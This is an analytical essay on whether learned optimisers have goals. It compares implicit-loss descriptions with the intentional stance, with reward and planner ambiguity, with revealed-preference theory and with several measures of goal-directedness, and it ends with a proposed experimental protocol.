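A ball sinking down the side of a bowl of thick syrup moves at a velocity proportional to the slope beneath it, so it performs gradient descent on its height almost exactly, but few people would say it has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make a similar point about a falling stone in *Agents and Devices*. If we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly.

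A defender of the argument could use "optimise" in a weak sense, to mean any reliable tendency towards low values of a function. The ball then optimises its height, but it is no longer plausible that whatever a system optimises is its goal. That claim is more plausible in the stronger sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, but the ball does not optimise in that sense, because it neither represents its height nor searches. The second and third premises therefore need different senses of "optimise" to be plausible.

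Unlike a ball rolling downhill, a learned optimiser computes its steps. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimisers because they search for parameter settings that do better on an explicit objective, but that objective is the task loss, not the implicit loss. The code for weight decay contains the term −λθ but never computes the implicit loss L + (λ/2)‖θ‖², and Lion's code never checks whether a weight is within the bound 1/λ.

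Using the gradient of an implicit loss L̃ may not be enough for a system to represent L̃. The gradient determines L̃ up to a constant, but the slope under a ball rolling in a bowl determines the bowl's shape in the same way, and the ball presumably doesn't represent the bowl. A stricter criterion is that the system uses the value of L̃, for example by rejecting a step that raises it or by choosing the lower of two minima. This may be too strict, because plain gradient descent does neither, even with the task loss.

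Requiring a goal to be explicitly represented may also be too strict. Humans pursue goals, but probably no part of the brain encodes a single function that the rest maximises. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define". The 2019 paper assumes that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but leaves open whether it is in fact necessary or sufficient. The absence of L̃ from the code therefore weakens the case that the optimiser has a goal, but doesn't rule it out.

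### A description that fits or an objective in use

The third premise also moves from a description of behaviour to a claim about what produces it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would sometimes accept this step. On his account of the intentional stance, we may treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps us predict it, and we need no further fact about its internal workings.

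*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops this idea mathematically under the name "as-if" agency. Researchers disagree about whether thermostats are agents or only behave as if they were, and the as-if approach applies either way. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that a system generally has many interpretations as an agent. For example, the tanh rule is gradient descent on two different losses in two metrics, and both descriptions predict its updates perfectly. If prediction alone justifies attributing a goal, the tanh rule has two goals, and neither is more informative about its mechanism than the other.

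A goal description is more useful when the mechanical description is long. Orseau and colleagues compare a thermostat with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. For the thermostat, "start heating if it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". The AlphaGo network can play well without any search, but describing it mechanically means listing a huge number of weights, so "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter. Learned optimisers can be closer to the thermostat. The network in STAR has only about 200 weights, and listing them describes it exactly. An implicit loss would mainly help to predict what the optimiser does without running it.

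### What the optimiser adds to the loss it receives

A complete goal would tell the system what to aim for on any task. A learned optimiser gets most of that from the user. If its implicit loss has the form

L̃ = L + R,

with the same R for every L, only R comes from the optimiser. The pull towards small weights in the experiment of Metz and colleagues might be such a standing preference. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which a model's objective points to information about what its trainers want instead of containing it. A learned optimiser's objective would then consist of a pointer to L and a small addition.

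A simple way to look for R is to run the optimiser on a constant loss. Every gradient is then zero, so any movement must come from the optimiser. The GRUs of Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not move the parameters when they received only zeros, so this test gave no sign of R. But the test can mislead about the form of R. On a constant loss, Lion shrinks every weight towards zero, which suggests a squared-norm penalty rather than the bound in its actual implicit loss.

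Another check is to multiply the task loss by a constant. In the first section's example of weight decay, multiplying the loss by 10 moves the end point from 0.8 to 0.976, because the penalty is then smaller relative to the loss. A rule that normalises its gradients would end at the same point with or without the multiplication. No fixed R could account for that, because the penalty would have to scale with the task loss.

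The pull towards zero could also reflect a belief rather than a preference. A statistician who assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and then finds the most probable weights given the data, minimises a loss with exactly this penalty. More data should weaken the influence of a belief, so if L is an average over n examples, the penalty's coefficient should fall as 1/n. A preference for small weights could keep the same coefficient as n grows. The end points on a single task cannot distinguish the two.

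### Momentum has an aim and fails the test

Near a minimum, momentum usually has complex eigenvalues, so no smooth metric makes it gradient descent on any implicit loss there. Yet by any ordinary standard, it serves the goal of lowering the task loss better than gradient descent does. On a quadratic loss whose curvatures range from 1 to 100, gradient descent with the best settings reduces the distance to the minimum by about 2 per cent per step, while momentum with the best settings reduces it by about 18 per cent per step in the long run. Momentum also brings the parameters back if something displaces them during the run.

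The symmetry and eigenvalue tests examine the path a system takes, but a goal mainly concerns where the system ends up. An agent with a goal may take a detour or overshoot. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a triangle takes 66 steps through a maze to reach a blue balloon, although the shortest path takes 36. Their method still classifies the triangle as an agent, because it would be unlikely to reach the balloon by chance. Failing the gradient test is therefore weak evidence against a goal, just as passing it is weak evidence for one.

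### When a reward cannot be separated from a planner

Inferring a system's aim from its behaviour requires an assumption about how the system pursues that aim. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. The observer sees only the policy, so every pair with p(R) = π fits the observed behaviour equally well.

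Any reward can be part of a compatible pair, since one can define a planner that produces π whatever the reward. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, also fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair with reward −R and a planner that seeks the worst outcome. Watching the person in more environments need not help, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever someone does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward makes the shortfall at least half the greatest possible.

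The simplest pair is probably not the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in any reasonable programming language the trivial pairs are among the simplest, because a short program can build them from the policy. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original. A realistic account of human biases is probably more complex, because it has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it.

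For a learned optimiser, the loss corresponds to the reward and the metric to the planner. The ambiguity is smaller, because a metric must be positive definite. The pair (−M, −L̃) would give the same updates as (M, L̃), but −M is not a metric. The definition therefore assumes that the system moves towards what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative and argue that they cannot be inferred from observation alone.

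Preferring the simplest pair of loss and metric has the same weakness, since it won't reliably select a different loss in an ordinary metric over the task loss in a strange one. Wherever the rule u reduces the task loss L, a short formula turns u into a metric that makes it gradient descent on L. The pair of L and this metric is therefore hardly more complex than u and L, which we already have. Any other pair also yields u through a short formula, so it cannot be much simpler than u.

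The pull towards the origin raises the same problem. The optimiser of Metz and colleagues makes the same updates whether we describe it as minimising L plus a penalty or as minimising L with a biased method that drifts when the gradient is zero. The drift is part of the aim under the first description and an error under the second.

### How economists recover a utility function

Economists have a positive result on a similar question. The theory of revealed preference, which Armstrong and Mindermann mention, derives people's preferences from their choices by assuming that the choices are rational. This assumption makes an exact test possible.

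Let xᵢ(p, m) be the amount of good i that a consumer buys at prices p with income m. The Slutsky matrix has the entries

Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

Each entry of the matrix S measures how purchases of good i respond to the price of good j if income rises just enough to keep the old purchases affordable. If the consumer maximises a utility function within a budget, S is symmetric and negative semidefinite, meaning that vᵀSv is never positive for any vector v. The integrability problem of demand theory is to recover a utility function from the consumer's purchases. Under technical conditions, a utility function that explains every purchase exists if the consumer spends the whole budget and S has both properties.

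The recovery resembles the recovery of an implicit loss by integration. Let e(p) be the income needed to reach a fixed level of satisfaction at prices p. It has to satisfy

∂e/∂pᵢ = xᵢ(p, e).

Symmetry of S ensures that these equations are consistent, as symmetry of J ensures that adding up the updates gives the same L̃ along every path. Negative semidefiniteness ensures that the solution has the shape of a minimum cost. With two goods the symmetry holds automatically, just as every continuous rule with one parameter is gradient descent on some loss. With three goods it can fail. Suppose that coffee, tea and cocoa have equal prices, and that a consumer replaces coffee with tea when coffee gets dearer, tea with cocoa when tea does, and cocoa with coffee when cocoa does. In suitable units,

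S = [[−1, 0, 1], [1, −1, 0], [0, 1, −1]].

This matrix is negative semidefinite but not symmetric. Each response is sensible on its own, but no utility function explains all of them.

The result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because demand theory fixes the planner in advance by assuming that the consumer always picks the best affordable bundle. The economist also knows the prices and the consumer's income. Fixing the metric plays the same role for an optimiser. Updates in a known metric determine L̃ more precisely, up to a constant, whereas choices determine utility only up to an increasing transformation.

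Demand theory also suggests a test that momentum can pass. Add a small linear term b·θ to the task loss, so that bᵢ acts as a price on θᵢ, and record the point θ* where the run settles. If the optimiser minimises L̃ + b·θ, then ∇L̃(θ*) = −b, and so

∂θ*/∂b = −(∇²L̃)⁻¹.

At a minimum with positive curvature in all directions, this matrix is symmetric and negative definite, whatever route the optimiser takes. For momentum it is −H⁻¹. The test can still fail. Take L = ½‖θ‖² and the rule

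u = −P∇L − θ, with P = [[1, −1], [1, 1]].

The response matrix is then [[−0.6, 0.2], [−0.2, −0.6]]. Raising b₁ lowers the final θ₂, but raising b₂ raises the final θ₁, so no implicit loss of this kind accounts for the end points. The test assumes that a term added to L carries over unchanged to L̃, and that assumption would need a separate check.

### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Several researchers have defined measures of goal-directedness that don't require gradient descent. Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system may be a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed mapping, or an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal but sometimes errs. They give both explanations equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule to the observed actions.

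In one set of experiments, a triangle moved through a grid containing four coloured balloons, the only possible goals. The method compared two explanations of the triangle's path. It could be an agent pursuing a balloon, or a device that chose each move from the last move and the type of cell ahead. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device explanation was far more probable. When it started towards one balloon and then changed to another, the method classified it as a device unless the agent model allowed occasional changes of goal. The classification therefore depended on which agents the observer considered.

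Applying this to a learned optimiser would mean comparing a device model, such as a fitted version of Adam, with agents that approximately minimise L, L plus a penalty, or another loss from a list fixed in advance. A tendency towards small weights would count as a goal only if the penalty predicted updates on many tasks better than a simple reactive formula with a similar number of adjustable settings, and Adam with weight decay would be a strong competitor.

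MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much a utility function improves predictions over random guessing. For each achievable level of success, they take the most random policy that reaches it, then pick the one that best predicts the observed choices. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is that policy's gain in average log-probability over a uniform guess. A mouse that always chooses the path to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. The score is zero if the system's decisions cannot affect the utility.

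A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure is the same whether the system pursues the utility or its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a sign could be added to distinguish the two. They also found that scores for optimal policies in a small grid world fell as the target region grew from one square to four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of a goal. By the same reasoning, reaching the bottom of a simple bowl is weak evidence of what an optimiser's goals are.

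The score depends heavily on which target variables we choose. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so we shouldn't score an optimiser by its updates alone. Scoring each step as a separate choice can also mislead. In the earlier momentum run with β = 0.9 and αh = 0.1, 11 of the first 19 steps go towards the minimum and 8 go away from it, which gives a score of about 0.01 per step, compared with 0.69 for gradient descent with the same αh. Yet after 100 steps, the run's distance from the minimum is less than 1 per cent of what it was at the start. The target variables should therefore describe where a run ends. They should also include the task loss, because MacDermott and colleagues note that the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions shows fully only if the targets include the instruction.

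The optimiser's state also needs an interpretation. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a formal test of whether a system's internal state encodes beliefs about hidden facts, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. A running average of minibatch gradients could be interpreted as a belief about the true gradient. The test would then require the update to be optimal given that belief and the goal, which is a much stronger condition than the average being useful.

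In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, navigate grids while they varied the grids in controlled ways and measured its internal activity. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. When they placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They also decoded from the model's activations a rough map showing its position and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map.

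The equivalent test for an optimiser is to change the coordinates of a task without making it harder. Shifting the loss function and the starting point by the same amount shifts the path of gradient descent by that amount and changes nothing else. An optimiser biased towards small weights would behave differently. Like the language model with the key, a learned optimiser might also pursue something that used to help in meta-training. Internal evidence would be a quantity in the optimiser's network that tracks the supposed penalty across tasks.

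Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random and optimal behaviour then look the same, so whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models its choices. The same problem arises for an optimiser if the loss falls over time whatever the optimiser does. Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse's behaviour in one maze is consistent with wanting this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Testing an optimiser on new tasks can rule out some of the penalties that fit a run, but any choice of tasks will leave finer distinctions untested.

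Looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because interpreting its internals also requires an assumption about what counts as goal-directed. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) trains classifiers on the activations of models trained with sparse or dense loss functions, and treats sparsity as the mark of goal-directedness. The classifiers can only be as good as that assumption. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system. An implicit loss can meet that standard if the fit holds beyond the data used to find it, even if the loss isn't a goal in any deeper sense.

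### Evidence that would support an attribution

The strongest evidence that an implicit loss is a goal would be a single formula that turns each task loss into an implicit loss and, together with a simple metric, predicts what the optimiser does in situations not used to fit them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions may distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because a spurious goal may predict behaviour only on the original distribution. One could test the supposed preference for small weights as follows.

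1. **Fix the hypothesis.** Estimate λ in L̃ = L + (λ/2)‖θ‖² on a few tasks, in the ordinary metric or in another that one has chosen for independent reasons. Then keep λ and the metric fixed.
2. **Predict new tasks.** Include losses whose minima lie far from the origin and losses multiplied by a constant. Compare the predictions with those of the task loss alone and of a simple reactive rule such as Adam with weight decay.
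3. **Disturb the run.** Move the parameters halfway through, and also reset the optimiser's state in some runs. If L̃ has a single minimum, the run should return to it each time.
4. **Change the meta-training.** Train one optimiser on tasks whose minima cluster around 5 instead of 0. If it is drawn to 5, it has learned where minima usually lie, and "prefers small weights" was the wrong description, much as "seeks doors" would be wrong for an agent that seeks red things.
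5. **Intervene in the network.** Replace the parameter values that the optimiser receives as input with the same values shifted by a constant. If the pull depends on them, its target should shift by the opposite amount while the optimiser continues to reduce the task loss.

Metz and colleagues observed the pull on a single loss with two parameters. That is enough to suggest the hypothesis, but it tests none of these predictions. If all of them held, we could reasonably say that the optimiser has a standing preference for small weights, even if its path to them rotated. But if L̃ needed a new penalty or metric for each task, it would only summarise past runs.
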